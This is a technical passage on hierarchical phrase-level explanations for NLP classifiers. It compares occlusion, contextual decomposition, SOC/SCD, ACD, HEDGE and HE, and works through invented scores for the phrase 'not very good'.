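Occlusion breaks the rule because it removes one phrase while its partner is still in the sentence. In "not very good", occlusion gives +0.5 for "very", −0.6 for "good" and −0.5 for "very good", so subtracting the word scores from the phrase score gives −0.5 − 0.5 + 0.6 = −0.4. The marginal interaction of "very" and "good", with "not" as the context S, is −1.0 + 0.4 + 1.5 − 0.5 = +0.4, which has the same size but the opposite sign. The scores in this example are invented, but putting occlusion scores into the formula always gives minus the marginal interaction.

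So far the argument requires only that the two partners do not affect each other's scores. The interaction of "very" and "good" is +0.4 with "not" in S and +0.9 with S empty, and both values are legitimate. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this but choose the stricter condition and leave S empty. The shape of the tree gives a reason for this choice. "Very good" takes part in two interactions, first as the phrase that "very" and "good" form and then as the partner of "not". With "not" in S, the phrase adds −0.5. When "not" itself joins, it must be absent from the phrase's score, which is then 3.0. A node with a single number cannot hold both scores, and any word outside the phrase may become its next partner as the tree grows upwards, so the safe choice is a score that depends on none of those words.

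Jin and colleagues ask for two properties. Non-additivity means that a phrase's score is not simply the sum of its words' scores. Context independence means that the score does not depend on the words outside the phrase. Shapley values have neither property, while occlusion and contextual decomposition (CD) are non-additive but depend on context.

The simplest score with both properties comes from giving the classifier the phrase alone, as in the invented table for "not very good". Jin and colleagues call this Direct Feed and include it as a baseline that earlier work had neglected. On BERT, they implement it by turning off attention to everything except the phrase and the start marker. However, a classifier trained on whole reviews may respond unpredictably to a fragment. To show this, they trained an LSTM on the usual reviews plus isolated words with inverted labels. The LSTM was as accurate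 as before, but the correlation between Direct Feed's word scores and the coefficients of a linear model fell to −0.38, while the correlations for SCD and SOC stayed above 0.60. The training was artificial, but it shows that a classifier's output on fragments can be unrelated to how it uses the same words in sentences.

### How context enters CD and ACD

CD depends on context at every sigmoid and tanh, because it averages β's effect with γ present and with γ absent. A phrase that contributes β = 1 to a tanh's input can therefore contribute different amounts to the tanh's output in sentences that differ only in the surrounding words.

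| γ (from the other words) | Change when γ is present | Change when γ is absent | Share for β |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.202 | 0.762 | 0.482 |
| −0.5 | 0.924 | 0.762 | 0.843 |
| 0 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.762 | 0.396 |

The share ranges from 0.38, when |γ| is very large, to 0.84. The context can therefore more than double a phrase's contribution at a single activation. The result passes into the next step of the LSTM, where the context can change the contribution again.

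Singh and colleagues' rules for agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which builds a tree from CD scores, prevent context from directly affecting the phrase's score at a ReLU, since β_out = ReLU(β) contains no γ. However, context still affects the score through the bias. The rules divide each bias b between the phrase and its context in proportion to |Wβ| and |Wγ|, so the phrase's share shrinks as |Wγ| grows. With Wβ = 3 and b = 0.8, β_out is 3.8 if Wγ is 0 and 3.2 if Wγ is −9.

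The context can shift β by at most the size of the bias, but that shift can determine whether anything passes through the ReLU that follows. If Wβ is −0.3 and Wγ is 0, the phrase gets the whole bias of 0.8, and 0.5 passes through the ReLU. If Wγ is 0.9, the phrase gets only a quarter of the bias, its total is −0.1, and nothing passes. A deep network has many units near this threshold, though nobody has measured how much the leak alone changes the phrase scores of a text classifier. Jin and colleagues did not test whether the leak or something else makes ACD's scores poor.

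### N-context independent importance

Jin and colleagues keep the phrase in a sentence, where the classifier's behaviour is meaningful, and remove the influence of any particular neighbours by averaging over many. For a phrase p in a text x, they define N-context independent importance as

φ(p, x) = E[ s(x₋δ ; x̂δ) − s(x₋δ \ p ; x̂δ) ].

δ stands for the words within N positions of the phrase, x₋δ is the text without them, and x̂δ is a set of replacements. The first term is the classifier's score for the text with the replacements, and the second is its score for the same text with the phrase masked. E is the average over replacements, weighted by their probability given the rest of the text. When N is 0, no words are replaced and the formula is ordinary occlusion. When N covers the whole text, the formula gives the average effect of masking p over all texts that contain p, and no longer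 depends on x.

In "not very good", the phrase "very good" has one neighbour. The next table shows four possible replacements for "not", again with invented scores.

| Replacement | Score with "very good" | Score with the phrase masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| was | 2.9 | −0.1 | 3.0 |
| truly | 3.4 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| hardly | −0.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Average | | | 2.15 |

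The subtraction keeps the 0.3 from "truly" out of the phrase's score. The average of 2.15 is much closer to the 3.0 the phrase scores alone than to the −0.5 that occlusion gives in the real sentence. It is below 3.0 because one of the replacements was a negation.

The argument sets S to the empty set, whereas the definition fills S with plausible words and averages over them. Under the definition, the score of a phrase therefore includes its typical interactions with its typical neighbours. For example, when "not" is scored with N = 2, the sampling replaces "very good". Suppose half of the replacements are positive phrases, where "not" lowers the score by 3.5, and half are neutral phrases, where it lowers the score by 0.5. "Not" then gets −2.0 instead of −0.5, and its interaction with "very good" becomes −1.0 − (−2.0) − 2.15 = −1.15, against −3.5 in the original tree. Most of the negation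 has moved from the interaction into the score of "not". A reader may like that, since "not" is a word that negates. But each of the three scores in the subtraction is now an average over a different set of contexts, so the result is no longer exactly a marginal interaction for any one S.

### The two algorithms

Long phrases rarely occur twice in a training corpus, so φ is hard to estimate directly by averaging over real sentences. If a phrase occurs only in the sentence being explained, the average has a single term and reduces to occlusion. Both algorithms therefore use a language model, a network that predicts words from other words. Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM language model in both directions on the classifier's training texts. Given the phrase and any words beyond the N positions, the model samples K sets of neighbours. They used K = 20 and N = 10.

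SOC then needs only the classifier's outputs:

1. Put a sampled set of neighbours into the text and record the logits.
2. Replace the phrase with padding tokens, keep the same neighbours, and record the logits again.
3. Subtract, and average the differences over the K samples.

SOC works with any classifier because it doesn't use the classifier's internals. It runs the classifier 2K times per phrase, or 40 times at the recommended K = 20. Scoring all 210 phrases of a 20-word review therefore takes up to 8,400 runs, plus the language model's computation, compared with about 210 passes for CD.

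SCD uses the sampled texts inside the network. It feeds each one to the classifier and records the input h of every activation function, then decomposes the network as CD does, with a new rule at each activation:

β_out = the average over the recorded inputs h of [σ(h) − σ(h − β)].

Since h − β is the contribution of everything except the phrase, the rule measures what β adds in each sampled context and takes the mean. If β is 1 and three samples give h = −1, 1 and 3, the differences are 0.202, 0.762 and 0.031, and β_out is 0.332. The γ of the actual sentence does not appear. SCD also drops the half of the CD rule that compares σ(β) with σ(0), so it no longer gives fixed weight to the case where the rest of the network's input is missing. (Transformers need some further rules, because they normalise their vectors.)

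To choose N and K, Jin and colleagues measured how well the scores agreed with the SST phrase labels and with linear coefficients. Agreement rose with K. It also rose with N at first and then levelled off, which they take as evidence that distant words seldom interact with a phrase. When they filled the neighbouring positions with padding instead of sampled words, agreement was much worse at the same N. The labels and coefficients both describe words and phrases apart from any sentence, so they were likely to favour a larger N whatever the classifier was doing, and they give little evidence of which N best explains one prediction.

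Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, object that SOC samples the context but still replaces the phrase with padding, so the classifier receives unnatural text. In their example, "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with padding lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.979 to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with the word "a" gives a probability of 0.977. They instead use BERT to propose replacements for the word and average over them. Jin and colleagues had considered a second round of sampling for the phrase, especially for long phrases, but found no evidence that it helped.

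For single words, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, compared the method of Kim and colleagues with plain deletion on three datasets and found no evidence that it was better. They also found that the method gives near-zero scores to words that are easy to predict from context. In "a good stepping stone", BERT predicts "stepping" with a probability of 0.979, so the average over replacements is almost the same as the original output. The score for "stepping" stayed near zero even when they randomised the classifier's weights. However, natural replacements did improve LIME, an explanation method that removes about half of the words at once, on tests that retrain the classifier after removing the highest-scoring words. It is still unclear whether replacement works better than deletion for phrases of several words, which fall between these two cases.

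### Does a phrase score have to be non-additive?

The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) repeats the claim that CD-based methods should satisfy non-additivity. This is too strong as a requirement on every score. In a bag-of-words logistic regression, "very good" contributes exactly the sum of what "very" and "good" contribute, so a method that scored the phrase differently would report an interaction that the classifier does not have. SOC handles this case correctly, provided the padding token contributes nothing. The neighbours proposed by the language model cancel in the subtraction, so each phrase gets the sum of its coefficients and every interaction is zero. A method should be able to score a phrase differently from the sum of its parts when the classifier has an interaction between them, and should otherwise give the sum.

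Additivity is sometimes a useful assumption even for large models. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out for language model prompts by assuming that the scores of a paragraph's sentences nearly add up to the effect of removing the paragraph. It scores the paragraphs first, then scores sentences only in the high-scoring ones. This shortcut would fail for a paragraph whose last sentence retracts the others, and it would be a poor choice inside a phrase for the same reason. In *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, Zheng, Deng and Zhang treat a mismatch between a group's score and the sum of its members' scores as a conflict to explain for that particular model and group. They trace the conflict to interactions in the model and extend the Shapley value to groups.

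### One sentence or a whole corpus

A fully context-independent score is no longer about the review being explained. "Good" gets the same score in every review, including one where it had no effect on the classifier's prediction. Jin and colleagues accept this and describe their approach as treating hierarchical explanation as a global explanation problem. They argue that global scores can still explain an individual prediction once a tree organises them, and they also suggest using several kinds of explanation together.

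The reply has some force because the word scores and all the interactions add up to the score at the top of the tree, where the phrase is the entire text. There are no neighbours to sample at that point, so the score is the classifier's actual output minus its output on padding. Anything peculiar to this review must therefore appear somewhere among the interactions, but the tree may not show where it came from. If an early "supposedly" leads the classifier to discount "good" fifteen words later, the effect appears only at the node where the two spans meet, which may be the last one, as an interaction between two long phrases.

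Context independence is a clear advantage for questions about a corpus, where a score specific to one sentence would get in the way. Jin and colleagues extract classification patterns from their trees, such as "a sister" followed by a person's name for the relation between siblings. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020) averages SOC scores over a test set to find the words that a hate-speech classifier relies on most, with particular attention to names of groups such as "muslim". *Reproducibility Report* (2021) re-examines that work and describes how the 2020 paper's training procedure pushes the SOC scores of such names towards zero. It also describes a version that needs less computation because it leaves out the sampling. *Power of Explanations* (2022) averages SOC scores over misclassified texts only and looks for words whose average contribution to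 the errors exceeds a threshold.

Recent work on language models has mostly studied the opposite problem, which is finding the parts of a particular prompt that produced a particular response. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) defines a token's importance as the effect of leaving it out of the prompt, and gives an algorithm that estimates all these effects to within a chosen error. If the model satisfies a stability condition, the number of runs depends on that error and not on the length of the prompt. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) scores a group of tokens by the information it adds about the output when the rest of the prompt is fixed. This score is never negative, so it can show that "not" matters in a sentence but not that it reverses anything.

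*A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers a rival definition that measures context dependence directly. It defines the interaction of two groups of words as the change in one group's score when the other group is removed. With the example's numbers, occlusion gives "not" a score of −4.0 when "very good" is present and −0.5 when it is absent. The change is −3.5, the same interaction that Jin and colleagues' formula gives from the scores of the isolated phrases. The two results always match when both calculations remove words in the same way. The context dependence of occlusion scores is therefore useful if one compares two scores of the same phrase and does not subtract scores that each depend on the other phrase. However, this method takes more computation. An earlier version, *Generating Hierarchical Explanations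 on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022), needs about n² score calculations for a text of n words, so its experiments use a simple word score.

### Context that returns through the sampler

SOC and SCD do not achieve full independence in practice. The language model samples neighbours that fit both the phrase and the words beyond the N positions, and those words stay in the classifier's input. Suppose a review reads "The plot is thin, the jokes are stale, and the ending is not very good", and N is 2. For the phrase "good", the language model replaces "not very". Because "thin" and "stale" are still in the context, it may well sample another negation, which lowers the score of "good". The same word would score higher in an enthusiastic review. With N = 10 the influence is smaller, but about half or more of a 40-word review still remains. A related problem arises when strong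 evidence outside the sampled region has already saturated the prediction, so that masking the phrase changes little. For that case, Jin and colleagues suggest replacing occlusion inside SOC with Shapley values.

Sampling the neighbours without regard to the remaining words would remove the leak but produce texts that no one would write. Researchers have long disputed a similar choice for Shapley values. An interventional value sets a feature to a baseline regardless of the others, and a conditional value averages over what the feature would probably be, given the others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional value for almost every use, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional value in risk management, because the interventional one tests the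 model on inputs that never occur. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right choice depends on the application. SOC combines the two by sampling the neighbours conditionally and setting the phrase to a fixed baseline.

Some words also have no single meaning to score. "Sick" is an insult in one review and slang praise in another, and a context-independent score averages the two in the proportion the language model generates them. If the model's film reviews mostly use the word as an insult, the tree for "a sick soundtrack" begins with a negative "sick" and shows a large positive interaction with "soundtrack". This looks like the reversal in "not bad", but the classifier may have resolved the sense of "sick" before it computed any sentiment, so that no sentiment was reversed. Neither the phrase score nor the interaction can distinguish the two cases. Jin and colleagues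 note that their formulation also allows context-dependent interactions, in which some words stay in place as S. Keeping "soundtrack" in S would give "sick" its slang sense, but the interaction between the two words would then disappear from the tree.

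## Building the tree: merging words upwards or splitting the sentence downwards

CD, SCD and SOC can score any phrase, but a 20-word review has 210 phrases, and over a million possible groups if the words need not be adjacent. That is too many scores to read, so a tree shows a small selection. If every group splits into exactly two parts, the review's tree has 39 nodes, 20 of which are single words. Singh and colleagues, who designed ACD, cite psychological research according to which people prefer explanations that are simple but informative. Earlier methods either ignored interactions or left users to search through the possible groups by hand.

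Choosing the tree is difficult because there are about 1.8 billion ways to divide a 20-word text into nested pairs. Even "not very good" has two, [not [very good]] and [[not very] good]. The tree can come from a parser or be built from the phrase scores themselves. INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), the code for the paper by Jin and colleagues, can either score the phrases of the SST parse trees or build a tree from the scores using ACD's procedure. ACD starts from single words and merges upwards, while HEDGE starts from the whole text and splits downwards. Both are greedy, meaning they make the choice that looks best at each step and never revise it.

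### ACD: growing phrases one word at a time

ACD keeps its candidate groups in a priority queue, a list that always releases its highest-scoring entries first. For text, the algorithm has five steps:

1. Score every single word with CD and put all the words in the queue.
2. Take out the groups whose scores pass a threshold, set by a parameter k of 90, and add them to the tree.
3. For each group taken out, form new candidates by adding the adjacent word on the left or on the right.
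4. Put each candidate in the queue. Its priority is the joining score, which is the candidate's CD score minus the CD score of the group it grew from.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the tree covers every word.

For images, the candidates add adjacent pixels instead of words, and k is 95. After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm merges the remaining groups one by one.

Singh and colleagues describe the threshold in two conflicting ways. The text of their paper selects all groups "within k% of the highest-scoring group", but their pseudocode selects the top percentile of the queue. The helper functions in ACD's code, which INK Lab reuses, follow the pseudocode and select every score at or above the 90th percentile. Suppose the queue holds ten scores: 2.0, 1.9, 1.85 and seven near zero. The percentile rule selects only the 2.0, while a rule that accepts scores above 90% of the best one selects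 three groups. With a percentile, the number of groups selected per round depends mainly on the length of the queue. Ten or fewer distinct scores yield one group per round, and twenty yield two.

Both readings give the same result for the invented scores of "not very good". The scores in the table are for the positive class, and a word leaves the queue once a larger group in the tree contains it.

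| Round | Queue | Taken out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | good 2.0; very 0.1; not −0.5 | good |
| 2 | very good 3.0 − 2.0 = 1.0; not −0.5; very 0.1 | very good |
| 3 | not −0.5; not very good −1.0 − 3.0 = −4.0 | not |

After the third round the tree covers every word, and the last two groups join to form the whole sentence. The result is [not [very good]], the same tree that Singh and colleagues draw for this phrase in their toy example.

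The pseudocode omits the rule about removing words. Followed literally, it would leave "very" in the queue until the third round, when it would produce the candidate "not very". This overlaps with "very good", so one tree cannot contain both. The helper functions avoid the problem by storing one group number per word for each round, so that no word can be in two groups at once. They can also merge several existing groups in one round, placing the merged group one level above the highest of its parts. This matters because the trees in the paper sometimes join two long phrases directly, although the pseudocode adds only single words.

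ACD scores only the candidate phrases it reaches while merging, which saves computation when each score takes many classifier runs. A single phrase that grows word by word to cover a 20-word review needs at most 58 scores, 20 for the words and two for each of the 19 extensions. At 40 classifier runs per SOC score, that is at most 2,320 runs, compared with 8,400 for all 210 phrases. ACD needs more scores if several phrases grow at once.

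### What the joining score measures

Singh and colleagues call the joining score the CD interaction score, but it differs from the interaction as Murdoch and colleagues had defined it. The interaction subtracts the scores of both parts, and the joining score subtracts only one. The text and the pseudocode of the ACD paper agree on this. For a group A and an added word w,

joining score = score(A and w) − score(A) = score(w) + interaction(A, w).

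In the example, the joining score of "very good" is 1.0, made up of 0.1 for "very" and 0.9 for the interaction. For "not very good" it is −4.0, made up of −0.5 for "not" and −3.5 for the negation. Here the word's own score changes little. It can matter more when a strong word stands next to the group. Suppose a review contains "truly good fun", with these invented scores:

| Group | Score | Joining score from "good" | Interaction with "good" |
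|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2.0 | | |
| truly | 0.1 | | |
| fun | 1.5 | | |
| truly good | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| good fun | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

ACD adds "fun" to "good" before it adds "truly", even though "truly" amplifies "good" and "fun" does not interact with it. In a bag-of-words model, every interaction is zero, and a word's joining score depends entirely on its own coefficient. ACD would still build a tree for such a model, adding words roughly in order of their coefficients, and the nesting would suggest a structure that the model does not have.

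The scores on the nodes are unaffected, so a reader can still subtract the scores of both parts from the score of a phrase and get zero. But the choice of nodes affects which interactions the reader sees. A rule that subtracted both scores would include "truly good" in the example's tree, and so show the only interaction in the phrase.

The joining score can also be negative, and by default the queue releases the most positive values first. A negation with a score of −4.0 therefore comes last, after every word that raises the class score. ACD's helper functions include an option to rank by absolute value instead. With this option, "not very good" would go to the front of the queue as soon as "very good" was in the tree, because its absolute value, 4.0, is the largest.

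### The Shapley interaction index

The interaction of "very" and "good" is +0.9 when the two stand alone but only +0.4 when "not" is present. ACD never has to choose between such values because CD works from one pass through the whole sentence. A method that removes words does have to choose, and the Shapley interaction index averages over all the possibilities. For two words i and j in a text of n words, it is

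I(i, j) = the sum, over all sets S of the other words, of |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! × Δ_S(i, j),

where Δ_S(i, j) is the marginal interaction that Jin and colleagues use, which simplifies to v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S). The weights look complicated, but they follow a simple rule. Every size of S receives the same total weight, 1/(n − 1), and the sets of one size share it equally. With four words in the text, S can contain zero, one or two of the other two words. The empty set gets a weight of 1/3, each of the two single words gets 1/6, and the pair gets 1/3.

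In "not very good" only one other word remains for each pair, so the index is the plain average of two values:

| Pair | Third word absent | Third word present | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | −1.5 + 0.5 − 2.0 + 0 = −3.0 | −1.0 + 0.4 − 3.0 + 0.1 = −3.5 | −3.25 |
| very, good | 3.0 − 0.1 − 2.0 + 0 = +0.9 | −1.0 + 0.4 + 1.5 − 0.5 = +0.4 | +0.65 |
| not, very | −0.4 + 0.5 − 0.1 + 0 = 0 | −1.0 + 1.5 − 3.0 + 2.0 = −0.5 | −0.25 |

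Each index is the interaction of the two words alone plus half of the −0.5 that arises only when all three words are present, so "not" and "very" get −0.25 although they do not interact by themselves. The strongest of the three interactions is between "not" and "good", which are not neighbours. A tree made of adjacent words can show it only through a phrase that also contains "very".

The players of the game can be phrases instead of words, which makes the index useful for building trees. If the current groups are "not" and "very good", their index equals their interaction, −3.5, because no other group is left to vary.

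### HEDGE: cutting the sentence where the interaction is lowest

Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation (HEDGE), which Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, introduced, uses the index to decide where to cut. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any model. At every stage HEDGE keeps a partition, a division of the text into consecutive spans that together cover every word. It begins with a single span, the whole text. For a text of n words, it repeats the following steps n − 1 times:

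1. For each span in the partition and each gap between two words in that span, compute the interaction φ between the part on the left of the gap and the part on the right.
2. Find the gap with the lowest φ in each span (the inner minimisation), then the span with the lowest such value (the outer minimisation).
3. Cut that span at that gap, replace it in the partition with the two parts, and save the new partition as the next level of the tree.
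4. Compute an importance score for each of the two new spans.

HEDGE splits the text until every word is its own span. Each level of its tree covers the whole text, whereas an upper row of an ACD tree contains only the groups selected so far.

The interaction φ is the Shapley interaction index with spans as players. The two spans produced by the candidate cut are the players i and j, and S ranges over sets of the other spans in the new partition. The value of a set is the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class when padding tokens replace all the words outside the set. Chen and colleagues note that one could instead replace the missing words with words drawn from the dataset and average the results, but this takes much more computation.

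The number of sets doubles with each additional span. In a partition of ten spans, each candidate cut has 2^8 = 256 sets, and each set needs four probabilities. Chen and colleagues therefore let S contain only neighbours of the two parts, assuming that a phrase interacts most strongly with the phrases next to it. They use m = 2 neighbouring spans. If these are the spans on the left and right of the pair, there are four sets, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and a candidate cut needs at most 16 runs of the classifier. A 20-word review has 190 candidate cuts over all the steps, so it needs at most 3,040 runs. The real number is lower because the first step has no neighbouring spans and needs only four runs per cut. According to Chen and colleagues, a larger m improves the results but requires more computation.

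The importance score in step 4 is separate from the interaction. It is

ψ(span) = f(span, predicted class) − the highest f(span, other class),

where f is the classifier's output on the span alone, with padding everywhere else. The score is positive if the classifier would still choose the predicted class from the span, and its size indicates how clear the choice would be. In a five-class sentiment task, a phrase can therefore support "positive" and still get a negative score because it supports "very positive" even more. Computing ψ takes one run for each new span, or 38 for a 20-word review. The code that accompanies the paper, UVa-NLP's *HEDGE*, saves the spans in order of importance, each as the positions of its first and last word, so that a user can look up the top phrase without drawing the tree.

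This score is almost the same as Direct Feed, the baseline that Jin and colleagues criticised because a classifier may respond unpredictably to a fragment. It also has no correction for the empty text. If a classifier leans towards "positive" when its whole input is padding, the score of every short span includes part of that lean. The interaction φ adds the output on the empty set back in, so a constant lean cancels out. The cuts and the scores in a HEDGE tree can therefore differ in quality.

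For "not very good" the predicted class is negative, so the scores in the earlier table change their signs: "not" supports the prediction with 0.5, and "good" opposes it with −2.0. The first cut has two candidates:

| Cut | Interaction φ |
|---|---|
| not \| very good | 1.0 − 0.5 − (−3.0) = 3.5 |
| not very \| good | 1.0 − 0.4 − (−2.0) = 2.6 |

The lower value is 2.6, so HEDGE separates "good" from "not very" and then splits "not very" into its two words. The table uses logit differences to keep the arithmetic simple. With the probabilities that Chen and colleagues use, the two values are 0.56 and 0.51, and the decision is the same but closer. The tree, with scores for the negative class, is

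```
             not very good   1.0
              /            \
       not very  0.4      good  −2.0
        /      \
   not  0.5    very  −0.1
```

The tree does not contain the phrase "very good", so a reader learns that "good" opposes the prediction and that the combination supports it, but not that the classifier scores "very good" as strongly positive.

### The lowest interaction is not always the weakest

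Chen and colleagues say their method detects the weakest interactions and cuts there. However, their formula takes the minimum of the signed φ values, which matches that description only if all the candidate values are positive or zero. If some are negative, the formula selects the most negative, which may be the strongest interaction in the text.

In the example, both values are positive, so the two rules agree. If one explains the positive class instead, the values become −3.5 and −2.6. The formula then cuts at −3.5, between "not" and "very good", while choosing the weakest interaction still means cutting at −2.6, so the two rules produce different trees.

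HEDGE always explains the predicted class, but interactions can still be negative for that class. Suppose a classifier labels the review "The acting is not good, but the story is wonderful" positive, and the only interaction is between "not" and "good", at −3.0 logits for the positive class. A cut between those two words has φ = −3.0, while every other cut has φ = 0. The formula cuts where φ is lowest, so it separates "not" from "good" first, and the phrase "not good" never appears in the tree. Cutting where the interaction is closest to zero would have kept the phrase together until the end. If the classifier had labelled the review negative, the same negation would have had φ = +3.0, and the formula would have kept it together. The formula therefore tends to preserve negations that support the prediction and break up those that oppose it.

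One could defend the signed rule by arguing that an explanation should keep together the words that jointly produce the prediction. That aim gives no reason to keep a phrase whole if its parts work against the prediction. But the cut points are not reliable evidence of where the classifier combines words, because the first cut may fall where it combines them most strongly.

Probabilities produce negative interactions even when the classifier combines nothing. Take two phrases that each add 3.0 to the positive logit difference and do not interact, so that together they give 6.0. The probabilities are 50% for the empty text, 95.3% for either phrase and 99.8% for both. The interaction is

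0.998 − 0.953 − 0.953 + 0.5 = −0.41,

since the second phrase has almost no probability left to add. HEDGE would cut between two such phrases before it cut at a gap with an interaction of zero. In a review full of praise, many of the early cuts may therefore reflect the shape of the softmax curve. Using logit differences would remove this effect, and it would also make HEDGE's interactions easier to compare with those of the methods that explain s.

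### One classifier, two trees

ACD's tree [not [very good]] and HEDGE's tree [[not very] good] describe the same classifier and use the same eight numbers. They differ mainly because ACD was run on scores for the positive class and HEDGE on scores for the negative class. If ACD explains the negative class, it also gives HEDGE's tree. "Not" then scores highest, at 0.5. "Not very" has a joining score of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, far above the −2.0 of "good", so "very" joins "not". The last step adds "good", with a joining score of 1.0 − 0.4 = +0.6.

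| Rule | Positive class | Negative class |
|---|---|---|
| ACD, highest joining score | [not [very good]] | [[not very] good] |
| ACD, largest absolute joining score | [not [very good]] | [not [very good]] |
| HEDGE's formula, lowest φ | [not [very good]] | [[not very] good] |
| Cutting at the weakest interaction | [[not very] good] | [[not very] good] |

ACD selects the phrases that add most to a class's score, so changing the class changes which word it starts from and which neighbours it adds. The trees for two classes may share only the single words and the whole sentence. With more than two classes, there is one tree per class. In a two-class model whose class scores are exact opposites, a rule that uses absolute values gives the same tree for both classes, though the table shows that different rules of this kind can give different trees.

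Singh and colleagues acknowledge that ACD's trees are class-specific when they test whether small adversarial changes to an image, designed to make the classifier err, also change the image's tree. They ranked the pixels of handwritten digits by the order in which they entered the tree, compared the rankings before and after the attack, and averaged the results for the original class and the wrong one. For five kinds of attack, the correlations were between 0.59 and 0.76. The same merging procedure with occlusion scores in place of CD gave only 0.13 to 0.26. The experiment concerns images and measures stability rather than correctness, but it shows that the same merging rule can produce very different trees depending on the scores it receives.

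Both trees of "not very good" are correct, since each node carries the classifier's score for that group. The tree for the positive class is probably closer to how most readers would explain the sentence, because it shows "not" reversing "very good". In Singh and colleagues' toy example, the classifier predicts "negative", but the tree includes "very good". With the invented scores, ranking the joining scores by sign for the predicted class would not produce that tree. Anyone who publishes an explanation tree should therefore name the class it explains and the rule that chose the groups. A reader who wants to understand a reversal may need the trees for both classes.

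### Does merging upwards accumulate errors?

HEDGE could also build the tree upwards, starting from single words and repeatedly merging the two neighbouring spans with the strongest interaction. Chen and colleagues report that this variant performed worse than splitting downwards. They attribute this to larger errors in calculating interactions at the bottom of the tree, where there are more spans. These errors then propagate as the spans merge.

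The first part of the argument holds for the index. For two single words in a 20-word review, an exact index would average over 2^18 = 262,144 sets of other words, while the neighbours-only version uses at most four. The first downward cut produces two spans that cover the whole review, so there are no other spans to leave out and the formula is exact. The inputs are also less extreme at the top. A cut in the middle of the review leaves half of it in place, whereas merging two single words with two neighbours gives the classifier at most four words among sixteen padding tokens. Since the first choice restricts all the later ones, it helps to make it where the calculation is most reliable.

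The claim that errors accumulate is weaker. Each interaction is computed from fresh runs of the classifier, not from earlier interactions, so the numerical errors do not add up. Only the grouping carries over, and a bad cut separates two words as permanently as a bad merge joins them. HEDGE's first cut in the example sentence separates "very" from "good", and no later step can rejoin them. Cutting downwards does postpone the least reliable calculations to the end, where a mistake affects only a short span.

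The evidence is one sentence, "a waste of good performance", and one model, an LSTM. In the upward tree, "waste" and "good" come together only in the last merge. The downward tree has the phrase "waste of good" at an intermediate level, where "waste" turns the positive "of good" negative. But the sentence has only five words, so for any pair of neighbouring words, restricting S to the pair's neighbours leaves out just one or two words, and the error from ignoring spans can hardly be large here.

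The word "of" may be a better explanation. It stands between "waste" and "good", so upward merging can unite them only after "of" has joined one side. A preposition has little effect on sentiment, so its interactions are likely to be weak and its merges late, and by then "good" may have joined "performance". Downward cutting only needs the gaps before "waste" and after "good" to have lower interactions than the gaps inside the phrase. If this is right, upward merging has trouble with phrases held together by words with little meaning of their own, and calculating the index more exactly would not fix it.

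Merging upwards and splitting downwards can produce different trees even when every interaction score is exact. For "not very good", merging the pair with the largest absolute interaction joins "very good" (0.65) rather than "not very" (0.25) and builds [not [very good]]. Splitting at the weakest absolute interaction cuts before "good" (2.6) rather than after "not" (3.5) and builds [[not very] good]. The upward rule measures how strongly "very" acts on "good", while the downward rule measures how much the whole sentence depends on each cut. With signed values, the two directions agree for either class in this example.

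Chen and colleagues also compare HEDGE with ACD directly, but the two methods differ in phrase score and joining rule as well as direction, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of direction. To isolate it, one could build trees in both directions for a few hundred SST reviews, using the same classifier, index and padding, and record how often the trees differ. If ignoring distant spans causes the differences, the trees should differ less when the experiment is repeated with a larger m.

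## Which words may form a group: neighbours, distant words, grammatical phrases

ACD and HEDGE build their trees from adjacent words only, so "not" and "good", the pair with the strongest interaction in the example sentence, never form a group of their own. Some researchers therefore let any words form a group, however far apart. Others still use phrases but get them from a grammatical parser instead of the classifier's scores.

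### The case against adjacency

Ju and colleagues call the restriction to neighbours the connecting rule and object to it for two reasons. First, attention in transformers relates all pairs of words in parallel, whatever the distance between them. Second, the words that support a classification may be far apart. In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In one of their examples, the evidence for entailment is "has a" together with "available". A tree of adjacent groups joins these only at the top, where the group is the entire input.

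They also give an example from sentiment classification, "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring". "Courage" and "is inspiring" belong together, but a group of adjacent words can contain both only if it also includes "repression".

The argument about transformers is the weaker of the two, because attention lets a classifier combine distant words, but a trained one may still combine mostly neighbours. We would have to measure whether it does so in a given review.

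### HE: merging the strongest pair at any distance

The algorithm that Ju and colleagues propose, HE, starts from an existing method of scoring words, either leave-one-out or LIME. It then works upwards:

1. Treat every word as its own group.
2. For every pair of groups, adjacent or not, compute how much the score of each group changes when the other is missing. Add the absolute values of the two changes.
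3. Merge the pair with the largest total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one group contains every word.

With leave-one-out, each of the two changes is the marginal interaction of the groups with all the other words present. For "not very good" the totals are:

| Pair | Interaction with the third word present | HE's total |
|---|---|---|
| not, good | −3.5 | 7.0 |
| not, very | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| very, good | +0.4 | 0.8 |

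HE therefore joins "not" and "good" first. (It works with probabilities instead of logits, but the first choice is the same.) The result is a third tree for the sentence, shown here with the classifier's score for each group alone:

```
            not very good   −1.0
            (interaction +0.4)
             /              \
     not … good  −1.5      very  +0.1
     (interaction −3.0)
       /        \
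   not  −0.5   good  +2.0
```

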